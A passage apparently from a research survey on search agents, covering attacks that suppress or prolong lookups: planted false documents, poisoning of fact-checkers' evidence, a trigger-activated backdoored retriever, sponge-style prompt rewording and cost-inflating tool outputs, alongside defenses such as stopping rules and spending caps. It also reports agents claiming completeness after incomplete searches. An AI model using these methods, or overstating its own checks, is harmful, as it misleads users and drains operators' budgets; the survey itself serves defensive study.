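Suppose r = 0.3, d₀ = 0.9 and d₁ = 0.4. The agent gives the false answer with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If it searched longer and r rose to 0.8, the probability would fall to 0.50. If it searched the same amount but used refutations better, so that d₁ fell to 0.05, the probability would be about 0.65. An agent can therefore fail because it doesn't find the evidence or because it doesn't use the evidence it has, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other.

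The size of r depends on a race between progress and stopping. Suppose a refutation takes m steps. Before each search, the agent stops with probability s, and each search completes a step with probability p. With no limit on the number of searches, the agent obtains the refutation with probability

r = ((1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p))ᵐ

With s = 0.2, p = 0.5 and m = 3, this is (0.4 / 0.6)³, or about 0.30. If the agent always gives the false answer when it stops too soon, it will answer falsely about 70% of the time, even if it never ignores a refutation. A larger search budget can't help, because the agent ends the search itself. If s is only an upper limit on the chance of stopping and p is a lower limit on the chance of progress, the formula gives the worst case. *DRNOISE* doesn't estimate s or p for any agent.

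The experiment shows how large the effect can be:

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the false document.)

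The researchers also counted GPT-5.4's searches, which fell from an average of 7.1 to 4.5 when they added the false document. This is one of the few direct measurements of suppressed lookups, because the tasks, the genuine records and the search tool were the same in both conditions. The agent also found a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45. A complete set isn't always necessary, since GPT-5.4 answered about 81 questions correctly without the false document, more than the 45 for which it found every record.

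In every run with the false document, the agent also retrieved at least one genuine record. In one of the three transcripts that the researchers examined closely, the agent stopped before it had enough evidence to settle the question. In the other two, it gave the false answer even though its searches had already returned records that contradicted it.

Another test removed the need to search by giving GPT-5.4 all the records at once. The model answered all 100 questions correctly without the false document and 91 with it. So it can usually resolve the conflict when it has all the evidence, which suggests that the larger problem is getting that evidence. But the test also changed how the agent worked, so it can't show exactly how many failures came from stopping early.

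The false document has an advantage because it gives the answer directly, while the genuine records require work. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that gave the true answer just as directly, GPT-5.4's correct answers rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. The source mattered less, since presenting the false answer as an anonymous forum post cut the rate of switching from 84.0% to 54.3%, but presenting it as an official audit didn't raise it. Requiring an agent to check before it answers recovers some of the lost accuracy.

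### False documents in long research reports

Agents that write long reports have more opportunities to find contrary evidence. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to two open-source research programs, each run with three models, and added documents that supported a false conclusion. No report endorsed the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one was in the pool the agent retrieved from.

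The timing of the agent's encounter with the document made a large difference. On average, 40.5% of reports endorsed the conclusion when the document arrived before the research began, 44.2% when it arrived partway through, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. Further research apparently gives an agent a chance to find something that contradicts or displaces a false claim. However, an attacker on the open web usually can't control this timing.

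As in the study by Chen and colleagues, position in the search results hardly mattered. Endorsement was 66.2% when the false documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. But the two studies' results differ on whether more sources help the attacker. In the open-source programs, going from one false document to three raised endorsement only from 54.7% to 61.0%, and adding more didn't raise it further. In Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as uploaded sources, three documents raised endorsement from 27% to 54%. Chen and colleagues also found their large effect in a Gemini model, so this sensitivity may be specific to Google's models rather than common to search agents in general.

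Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models with search access all judged it misleading. Three of those models also powered the research agents. These three could therefore recognize a document as false when asked to check it, but they often adopted its conclusion when they found it during a longer task. Similarly, a model can recognize that it needs a tool and still not use it.

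A false document can also do harm when the agent doesn't believe it. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted separately how often the agent accepted a forged document as evidence and how often it noticed that the document contradicted genuine ones, couldn't resolve the conflict and declined to answer. They placed the forgeries in search results and let an automated attacker revise its approach over three rounds, while the agent received descriptions of earlier attacks. The questions, drawn from three sets, required the agent to combine several facts.

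In the first round, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on one set fell from 88% to 11%. The agent accepted the forgery in 24% of cases and gave no answer in 65%. Most attempts therefore failed to spread the forged claim, but they still kept the user from learning the truth, which is enough for an attacker with only that goal. Other attacks keep the agent searching instead of making it give up.

Warning the agent about the attacker's current methods helped some models much more than others. On the same questions, GLM-5.1 answered 92% correctly without an attack, 30% under attack, and 82% under attack with the warning. Qwen3-Max also started at 92%, but the warning raised its accuracy under attack only from 20% to 22%. Even when the agent had an up-to-date warning, an average of 60.5% to 64.9% of attacks across five models and three sets of questions still produced one of the two outcomes, compared with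 37.5% for a fixed attack from earlier research. The experimenters inserted the forgeries into the search results, so these figures don't measure how often such pages would rank on the real web.

### Attacks, sales tactics and ordinary errors

These experiments cover three situations that can look the same to an agent. Chen, Chang, Zhou and Wang and their colleagues study deliberate attacks, in which someone plants content to change what an agent does. The marketplace benchmark studies commercial steering. Its prices and product details are all accurate and available to the agent before it buys, so a more thorough search would reveal the best choice. Zhu and colleagues use false documents to represent misleading material that is already on the web, whether or not anyone wrote it for agents. *DRNOISE* falls between attack and error because its false documents are planted deliberately but look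 like ordinary mistaken reports.

The same stopping rule can fail in response to attacks, sales tactics or errors, so experiments on the last two provide useful but indirect evidence about attacks. Attackers can revise their pages when agents learn to distrust them, while an outdated page doesn't change in response. A marketplace sets its own ranking and can put any product first, which most attackers can't do. A study that applies eight sales practices at once, or adds a false document to every task, measures how an agent copes under pressure, not how often it would fail in everyday use.

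An agent can't reasonably treat every sponsored product as an attack, since a sponsored product may be the best one, so it has to keep comparing that product with others. Comparison works against a forged page only if genuine pages are available and the agent gives them more weight.

### False information without a command

Many defenses against prompt injection look for commands in the text an agent reads. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that an attacker doesn't need commands. Suppose a shop's agent is comparing suppliers. A detector might catch a supplier telling the agent to ignore the competition, but the supplier could instead promise a large refund that it never intends to pay. An agent looking for the lowest price would then choose that supplier while correctly following its user's instructions. The false offer has the same form as an honest one, so the agent can't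 detect the lie from the text alone and has to look for other evidence about the claim and who is making it.

The results from Gemini 3 Flash support the first part of this argument. The model endorsed the attacker's product 2.3% of the time when Chen and colleagues hid instructions in a page, and 18.2% of the time when they hid false facts in the same places. Training models to resist commands may have protected them against hidden instructions but not against false facts.

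Schlichtkrull tested 19 models from 2025 and earlier on 60 invented scenarios. In each, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models passed on 61.7% to 98.3% of the documents without help, 3.3% to 76.7% when given a fact-check of the claim, and 0% to 31.7% when also given a warning about the source. These conditions test whether a model uses a refutation it is given, which corresponds to d₁ in the stopping model, but not whether an agent would decide to look for one.

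An agent that runs more searches to check a claim may also find evidence that an attacker has planted. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked two automated fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact. Both break a claim into smaller questions, search a collection of web evidence for each and combine the answers into a verdict. This gives some protection, because a false document about the whole claim may not match the narrower searches, and a wrong answer to one question may not change the verdict.

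The attack plants false evidence for each of the smaller questions. The researchers used real claims that the fact-checkers had judged correctly, with an average of 823 genuine pieces of evidence each. Adding 1% more, about eight false pieces per claim, reversed the verdict on 42.4% of claims in DEFAME and 46.0% in InFact. The false pieces made up almost two thirds of what DEFAME retrieved. An earlier attack that targeted only the main claim reversed 33.5% of verdicts in DEFAME and 35.8% in InFact.

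Both fact-checkers explain their verdicts, which helps the public judge those verdicts but also shows an attacker which evidence mattered most. When the attack didn't use the explanations to decide where to concentrate its false evidence, its success rate fell to 34.6% against DEFAME and 33.6% against InFact. Hiding the explanations would make this attack harder, but it would also make mistaken verdicts harder for users to notice.

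The experiment assumes that the attacker can add material to the evidence collection, and both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often the attack would work against a current agent searching the live web. But they show that the number of checks is a poor measure of safety if one person can write several of the sources. A defense that discarded retrieved documents that were unusually similar to one another reduced the attack's success rate to about 26% in both systems. The defense worked better against the earlier attack, whose documents resembled each other more closely.

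## Attacks that keep an agent searching

Some attacks make an agent search longer than the task requires. The attacker may want to run up costs, since the agent's operator pays for each search and for the text the model reads. Security researchers treat this as a form of denial of service, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) lists output length, tool calls, delay and serving cost among the ways to measure the harm. The attacker may also want the agent to use up its search budget (the number of rounds or amount of money the software allows) so that it gives up before it finds the answer. Extra searches also give a hostile page more chances to appear in the results.

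In the simple model of the decision, an agent keeps searching as long as it expects the next lookup to help. Results that look relevant but don't answer the question can keep it searching, because it still can't answer and another search still seems promising.

### How extra rounds add up

Each time the model chooses its next action, it rereads the context, including the results of earlier searches. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total:

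total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × R

N is the number of model calls, P is the length of the starting prompt and R is the average length of a result. The formula leaves out the model's own writing. Suppose P is 1,000 tokens and R is 500:

| Model calls | Tokens from rereading the prompt | Tokens from rereading results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 22,500 | 32,500 |
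| 20 | 20,000 | 95,000 | 115,000 |

Doubling the number of calls from 10 to 20 multiplies the total by about 3.5, and in longer runs each doubling nearly quadruples it.

The researchers tested attacks in which the attacker controls what an already approved tool returns, pads the results and encourages the agent to ask for more. Of 69 attack sessions with known prices, 51 cost more than $0.10 and the most expensive cost $3.40. None of nine harmless sessions cost more than $0.025, although they involved a different task. In a separate test, attacked and harmless sessions both lasted four turns, and the attacked sessions cost at most 1.31 times as much as the harmless ones. Most of the expense in the longer sessions therefore probably came from the extra turns, not from the padding alone.

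A limit on the length of each reply doesn't prevent a malicious tool from drawing an agent into a long series of calls. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that do this while still letting the agent finish its task. Across six models, the agents wrote 66 to 658 times as much text per request as with the honest tools. The software allowed 16,384 tokens per reply, but ten such replies can total 163,840. On one benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B completed at least 96.2% of the attacked tasks, compared with 98.1% normally, so checking the final answers would rarely have revealed the problem.

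### A retriever that prolongs the search

An attacker can also prolong a search by backdooring the retriever, without changing the agent or any document. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues did this with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that searched a copy of Wikipedia. The agent writes a new query each round, but the retriever also receives the user's original question every time, so a trigger in that question affects the whole search.

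The researchers trained retrievers for three goals: hiding evidence, repeating one document and prolonging the search. They tested each on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answers require facts from several documents, and 1,000 from TriviaQA. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer.

When the retriever hid evidence, the trigger lowered the score by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The losses were larger on HotpotQA, where the agent needs more documents. On questions without the trigger, the score stayed within 1.92 points of the original retriever's, so an ordinary quality test would probably miss the backdoor. Users can activate the backdoor by accident if the trigger is an ordinary word. On 90 unmodified questions that contained the trigger, scores were 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers.

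For the second goal, the retriever promoted an encyclopedia article about an Italian cathedral. With the trigger present, the article ranked in the top three results in every round for at least 99.8% of questions. Scores fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. The agent also searched for almost one extra round on average, although the researchers hadn't trained the retriever to prolong searching. In one example the researchers chose, the agent answered a question about a presidential helicopter with "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the article mentions.

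The retriever trained to prolong the search had a larger effect on the number of rounds. These are the results at the strongest of three settings:

| Average per question | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search rounds | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Tokens in the final context | 1,482 | 2,683 | 1,034 | 1,931 |
| Answer score | 54.8 | 25.9 | 80.8 | 56.9 |

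The number of rounds rose by 78–88%, the final context grew by 81–87%, and the time to completion rose by 80–126%. The context figures count the final context only once, so if the model rereads its context each round, the total number of tokens it processes rises by more. The researchers ran many questions at once, so the delay for a single user could differ.

This is direct evidence of induced lookups, because the agent, the documents and the questions were the same with and without the trigger. But the agent used a small model, and the results may not apply to stronger ones. The experiment also measured the resources used by prolonged search, not the effect of exhausting a budget, because the software allowed 100 rounds and no run reached that limit. In five selected examples with the evidence-hiding retriever, however, the agent used all five permitted searches and returned no valid answer.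 Without the trigger, it had answered the same questions correctly after one or two searches.

As with backdoors in an agent's own model, further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. The trigger still lowered scores by 23 to 30 points, whether or not the smallest weights were deleted before training. Xu and colleagues also studied how backdoored retrievers might evade backdoor detectors.

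### Reworded requests and contradictory documents

Jang and colleagues found that harmless changes in wording can alter when a system retrieves information. *Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested wording chosen by an attacker. The attacker can only send requests, and rewrites them to cause more tool calls while keeping roughly the same meaning. The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, with 12 tools, four agent frameworks and 1,775 tasks from 13 datasets.

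With a cap of 15 calls per task, the rewritten requests caused an average of 1.03 to 3.33 extra calls, depending on the model. With a cap of 40, they caused 0.88 to 3.57. Li and Wang also report that the share of runs that hit the cap rose by up to 26.5 percentage points at the lower cap and 24.2 at the higher one. The 24.2-point rise is hard to reconcile with the averages, because if almost a quarter of runs had newly reached 40 calls, the average should have risen by much more than 3.57, unless many other runs became shorter.

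Accuracy changed little. It fell by 0.4 to 2.6 points in seven of the eight combinations of model and framework, and rose by 0.9 points in the other. A user who looked only at the answers would have little reason to suspect an attack. The study measured the number of tool calls, not the money spent on them. Its tools included image analysis and code as well as search, so only some of the extra calls were lookups.

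A document can also raise costs without causing more searches. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested systems that retrieve five documents once and then answer. The most expensive version of their attack adds a document that contradicts the genuine ones, so the model reasons for longer about which to believe. The table gives results for 100 questions per model:

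| Model | Average output length, compared with no attack | Original answer kept when the document was retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.12 times | 75% |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.52 times | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.22 times | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.90 times | 51% |

(The last column divides two rates that the paper reports.)

The paper's abstract describes the attack as leaving answers intact, but this version often changed them. A milder version preserved 88% to 98% of the answers and still multiplied GPT-5's output by 7.55, but it raised the other models' output by only 3% to 22%. Because these systems never choose whether to search again, the results are only indirect evidence about search agents. A contradiction might lead such an agent to run more searches, but the experiment didn't test this.

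### Why agents don't stop by themselves

An agent could limit the damage by abandoning a source that keeps returning useless results. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this when a search tool fails with no attacker involved. The failed tool returned paragraphs from unrelated questions, and the agent could take at most eight actions.

The models recognized 97% to 100% of these results as useless but usually kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one without being forced to. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap between what models can recognize and what they do when deciding whether to call a tool.

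Telling the agents about the budget mostly changed when they stopped. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters tended to answer on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models made about twice as many calls to the failed source but were no more successful. A rule in the surrounding software worked better. After the agent judged five consecutive results useless, the software allowed it only to answer. This raised success, averaged over working and failing sources, by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes stopped because of the evidence, but it still exhausted its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have applied.

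The best number of useless results to tolerate depends on the source. In the main tests, failing sources either recovered within three results or never did, but a source that takes longer may recover just after the agent gives up. Zhang, Wan and colleagues also warn that an answer from memory may be outdated or wrong.

Long, unproductive searches are common without an attacker, so a high search count doesn't prove an attack. In failed runs that *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined, 45.4% of tool calls came after the decisive error and didn't fix it. On *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of web research on Korean subjects, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.09 searches when it was right and 9.21 when it was wrong, with a limit of 10. Harder questions probably explain part of that difference. Doubling the limit changed two other models' accuracy by −1 and +4 points.

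### Caps on rounds, time and cost

A cap limits the cost of an attack even if nobody detects it. A cap on rounds is easy to enforce but doesn't account for a few very long results. A time limit also covers slow tools, although a fast series of calls can still be expensive. A spending limit limits the cost directly, but the software has to check it before each new model call because it can't recover money already spent.

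Zhang, Xia and colleagues combined limits on the amount of text, its growth between calls, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed, at each of three levels of strictness. Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also built seven cases to test individual limits. At the middle level, none of these cost more than $0.105 before the software stopped it.

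The same limits can interrupt legitimate work. A cap of five consecutive tool-using turns stopped all 60 legitimate workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps. Replacing the cap with a rule that also depended on how fast the context grew removed these interruptions, although the spending limit still stopped seven workflows. In another test, a fixed limit of $0.10 stopped 9 of 24 tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of ten milestones. The agent completed 13 tasks under the fixed limit and 22 when the software released up to $0.16 after verifying progress, but the larger budget may account for that improvement.

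Shortening old results can reduce costs without ending the search. In tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another when the software replaced those results with short summaries of facts. They succeeded in only 2 of 12 with each provider when the software deleted the results.

### When a cap leaves a check unfinished

If an attacker fills an agent's searches with useless results until the agent reaches a cap, the agent may answer without the evidence it was looking for. This can have the same outcome as suppressing the lookup, but the log will contain a long search, so someone reading it may think the agent checked thoroughly.

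Some systems still give an answer when they reach their search limit. The memory system in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) stops after 20 rounds and runs the same final step as when it judges its evidence sufficient. It reached that limit on at most 4.7% of queries. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a system that makes the model write an answer from whatever it has found if the budget runs out before it has one. Either approach may produce a correct answer, but a user can't tell from the answer alone that the search was incomplete.

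Developers can't rely on the model to mention that its search may be incomplete. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every relevant document in large collections. Agents running GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra in OpenAI's Codex software missed 30% to 37% of the relevant documents on average. They rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection. No cap or attacker stopped these searches, so the agents had decided they were done.

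The software that enforces a cap can record when it stops a search and attach that fact to the answer. The agent should then report what it checked, what it could not confirm and whether any part of the answer comes from memory. If the shop's agent reaches its limit while checking for a battery recall, it would be misleading to say "There is no recall." The agent should instead say that it found no recall notice in five searches but didn't reach the manufacturer's recall list, and that the customer should check the list before using the laptop.

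## Rules that make an agent check

An agent that skips a search or ends one early relies on its own judgment that it knows enough. False memories, past success and misleading first results can distort that judgment. Some researchers therefore leave part of the decision to a rule that the surrounding software can enforce, however confident the model is. They have tested most of these rules on ordinary errors and outdated information, not on attacks.

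### Searching until every claim has evidence

Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, describe a stopping rule that depends on what the agent has found instead of how confident it is. Suppose the shop's agent wants to know whether the maker of a laptop's battery has recalled it. The rule, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. Before the first search, a small language model reads the question and lists the claims that the evidence must support. Here there might be two: who made the battery, and whether that company has recalled it.

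2. The agent searches.

3. A verifier, another small model trained for this purpose, compares each new sentence with each claim. It labels the pair "match" if the sentence supports the claim, "partial" if the sentence is on the right subject but doesn't establish the fact, and "null" if it is unrelated. Each claim keeps the best label it has received so far.

4. If every claim has a match, the software ends the search and the agent answers. Otherwise the agent can search again, for up to eight rounds.

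Roh and Han tested HALT on 1,000 questions from each of three sets, using two small agents that made opposite mistakes. The agent with 3 billion parameters seldom stopped by itself, and used up its search budget on 78% to 88% of questions. HALT cut its search rounds by 2% to 18% with almost no change in accuracy. (The savings reached 20% to 45% when the claims came from the benchmarks' own annotations, which a real system wouldn't have.)

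The agent with 7 billion parameters nearly always stopped by itself, but often before every claim had a match. In a second experiment, the software overrode those early stops and made the agent continue:

| Question set | Agent stopped before every claim had a match | Gain in overall accuracy from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51% | 7.1 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 64% | 2.8 points |
| MuSiQue | 79% | 3.6 points |

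This second use of the rule matters more for suppressed lookups. On the 511 HotpotQA questions where the agent had stopped too soon, continuing until every claim had a match raised accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. Using the entire search budget gave 31.1%, so searching after every claim had a match didn't help.

These agents searched small collections that contained the answer. When the smaller agent searched all of Wikipedia, every claim had a match on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions. Accuracy was 39.1% on those questions and 10.9% overall, so a complete set of matches was a useful sign that an answer was reliable.

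Roh and Han didn't test HALT against an adversary. The irrelevant material in their tests came from ordinary benchmark passages. The verifier judges only whether a sentence supports a claim, so forged evidence could end the search as easily as genuine evidence. The rule might still help against a false answer planted without supporting evidence. In *DRNOISE*, the planted document named the wrong supplier but didn't include the certificates and delivery records that would support that answer. A rule that required all of this evidence would probably have kept the agent searching.

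*Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate auditor instead of a list of claims. When the agent proposes to stop, the auditor tries to write an answer from the documents the agent has kept. It checks whether anything is missing, whether the documents support the answer and whether they fit together. If the attempt fails, the auditor names the gap and the agent has to search in a new direction.

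Without the auditor, the share of relevant documents in the final collection fell from 57.81% to 52.07% on one benchmark. But most of the auditor's rejections didn't lead the agent to a missing document. In 1,277 cases, the agent had already retrieved every document that directly supported the answer. In the other 1,667, it was missing at least one, and further searching found a missing document in only 347. Wang, Ji and colleagues didn't test an attacker either, and a forged document could support an answer well enough to satisfy the auditor.

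Blocking an unsupported answer doesn't make an agent look for a better one. *PRIME* (2026) describes a gate that authorizes only conclusions the evidence supports. The gate reduced false authorizations to zero in three models, from rates between 17.7% and 26.7%, but the agents then stopped before they found support for stronger conclusions. Guiding their search as well raised one model's score for useful, supported conclusions from 30.1 to 45.5. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) treats declining to answer as a third option when a search doesn't find what the question requires.

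### Reminders and reading back the result

HALT and the auditor act on a search that has already begun. The agents in *Experience Rot* often didn't start one, because an earlier success had made them stop reading the documentation. Xu and colleagues tried several ways to get the agents to check it again after a tool had silently changed.

When the documentation was complete, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 46% of tasks without any intervention. Announcing the change raised their success rate only to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt, because agents followed the instruction in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. Placing the same instruction beside the user's request made every agent search and raised success to 99%.

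The reminder also helps little when the documentation doesn't contain the answer. With incomplete documentation, every agent again searched, but the success rate was 25%, compared with 23% without the reminder.

Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mistakes raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. The agents still made the outdated call first and then repaired it, so they averaged 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about 3 for agents with valid experience. When the service returned the stored result without being asked, success rose from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a result that showed the mistake and didn't try again.

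Software could attach a reminder to every request, but this adds work when the agent's memory is right. With valid experience, the reminder raised the average number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6. Reading back a result shows only whether an action had the effect the agent intended, which limits its use against an attacker. If a planted memory gives an attacker's address as a colleague's, the stored email will show the address the agent meant to use, and the check will miss the error.

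### Rechecking when the reasons change

Constant reminders remove much of the benefit of having a memory. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to keep that benefit by making the agent recheck only conclusions whose basis has changed.

The paper's example is an agent that publishes software. The agent verifies a library, which passes partly because a component it uses passes, and that component passes partly because its signing key is valid. The agent remembers that the library passed. Weeks later, a user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Because the message doesn't name the library and the next request to publish the library doesn't name the key, an agent that recalls only a few records at a time may never see the library's pass and the key's revocation together.

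Tether, a system published in October 2026, uses a method called dependency-tethered memory. When the agent stores a verdict, it also stores the exact versions of the things the verdict depends on. When the agent later recalls the verdict, the software follows those dependencies through the entire memory. If anything along the chain has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and has a reason to check again.

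In the main test, users asked an agent to publish 2,903 items in 720 requests:

| Memory | Published, of items with a failed dependency | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether was nearly as safe as checking everything and used 37% fewer checks. A simpler rule, which discards every earlier verdict after any failure, was equally safe but used 32% more checks than Tether.

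The method depends on recording the links correctly. When users stated the dependencies in a different session from the verification, the agent published 9.4% or 22.1% of the items with a failed dependency, depending on which session came first. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, published 30.1% of such items even in the main test. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still verify everything if even one mistake would be unacceptable.

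These tests included no attacker. Every record was true when the agent stored it, and the verification tool gave correct results. If an attacker planted a conclusion with no recorded dependencies, Tether would have nothing to recheck.

### When checking adds risk

All these rules rely on checks bringing the agent closer to the truth. If attackers control some of the sources, a check can lead the agent further from it.

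Let m be the probability that the agent's memory is wrong, and r the probability that a lookup misleads it. Suppose the agent always believes the lookup. An agent that never checks is wrong with probability m, and one that always checks is wrong with probability r. Always checking is therefore more accurate only when r is below m. The shop's agent might face these invented probabilities:

| Situation | Wrong if it never checks (m) | Wrong if it always checks (r) |
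|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 2% |
| Poisoned memory | 30% | 2% |
| Hostile pages | 5% | 15% |
| Both | 30% | 15% |

Forcing an agent to look things up removes most of the damage from a poisoned memory, but it triples the error rate when the pages the agent retrieves are hostile. The attacker then doesn't need to trigger the lookup, because the developer's rule already does.

The same sum follows from the simple model of the decision. Since p_before is 1 − m and p_after is 1 − r, a lookup is worth its cost when

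(m − r) × V > c

With the earlier values of V = 10 and c = 1, m must exceed r by more than 0.1. Without an attack, the difference is 0.03, so the agent would do better to rely on its memory. The developer usually doesn't know m or r for a particular question, and an attacker can change either.

An agent can do better by answering only when memory and lookup agree, instead of always believing the lookup. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability m × r, which is 4.5% in the last row of the table. But they disagree on at least 36% of questions, and the agent then has to search further or ask the user. The errors may also not be independent, since one attacker could have written both the page that corrupted the memory and the page the agent finds when it checks. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the related problem that models adopt a source's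 wrong answer more often when they already find that answer plausible.

Zhu and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to protect research agents from false documents. Their first defense adds an instruction to the user's question, telling the agent to treat what it retrieves as unverified until it finds support from a primary source or from reliable sources that don't merely repeat one another. In their second defense, a reviewer searches for evidence on each important claim in the finished report. The reviewer keeps claims that the evidence supports, corrects those it contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest.

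They tested both defenses on one research program with three models. Without a defense, 60% to 76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion. The instruction lowered this to between 37% and 57%, and the review to between 20% and 58%. Using both worked best for two of the models, with a low of 15%. With the third, Intern-S1-Pro, using both gave 62%, which was worse than using only the instruction (57%) or only the review (58%).

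The reviewer used the same model as the original agent and searched the same collection, including the false documents. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it sometimes found the misleading evidence again and accepted it, so a second search offers little protection when it returns the same evidence.

### Deciding by the cost of a mistake

How much an agent should check also depends on what it is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored 60 days ago. An agent can reasonably use the address unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

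Suppose the address is wrong with probability 0.2. A check costs 0.1 and gives the right result 90% of the time. Declining to ship costs 1, and shipping to the wrong address costs L. The expected costs are:

- Ship without checking: 0.2 × L.

- Decline: 1.

- Check, then ship only if the check confirms the address: 0.1 + 0.26 + 0.02 × L. The check reports a problem with probability 0.26, and wrongly confirms a bad address with probability 0.02.

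The agent should ship without checking if L is below 2, check if L is between 2 and 32, and decline if L is above 32. At the highest stakes, even a successful check leaves too much risk, because the check might be wrong. A hostile source makes checks less reliable, so the agent should decline or ask a person at a lower L.

Wang, Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a gate called AMV-Guard. In their main environment, checking everything still let the agent take a harmful action in 23.7% of cases, partly because some facts had no available check and some checks were unreliable. AMV-Guard allowed no harmful actions and spent 38% less on checks. It was also more cautious, allowing an action in 44.2% of cases, compared with 62.7% when the agent checked everything.

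The advantage was less clear in a second environment. Harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases with AMV-Guard and 6.3% with constant checking, but the agent completed 28% of its tasks with AMV-Guard and 11% with constant checking. These experiments used outdated memories and noisy checks, but no attacker tried to corrupt either.

### Independent sources and copies

Several lookups can be much safer than one if their errors are independent. Suppose the agent consults three sources, each of which misleads it with probability r, and accepts the majority's answer. In the worst case, all the misleading sources give the same false answer. The majority is then wrong with probability

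3r² − 2r³

With r = 0.15, the probability that most of three independent sources are wrong is about 6.1%, well below the 15% for a single source. If the three sources are copies of one page, or one attacker wrote them all, they are all right or all wrong together, and the probability stays at 15%. If the sources are equally likely to be independent or to share one origin, the probability is about 10.5%.

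Counting websites is a poor way to judge whether sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a test that an answer passes only if its sources have at least two "evidence roots" between them. A source's evidence root is the place its support for a claim originally came from. Two newspapers that reprint the same press release share one root, while separate interviews or measurements count as separate roots.

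Models often fail to make this distinction. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, along with one news report or three identical ones. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets, labeled as one source |
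|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies from different outlets as confirmation, even when given a note that the copies came from one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when given the note, including true ones, so it apparently treated the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one report. All four models are well behind the best current models, and newer ones may do better.

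Software can remove copies of a report before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real news articles with inserted claims, showing the model only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from between 57% and 67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for copies reworded by a language model, and 34% when the rewording also added invented details. The model also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims.

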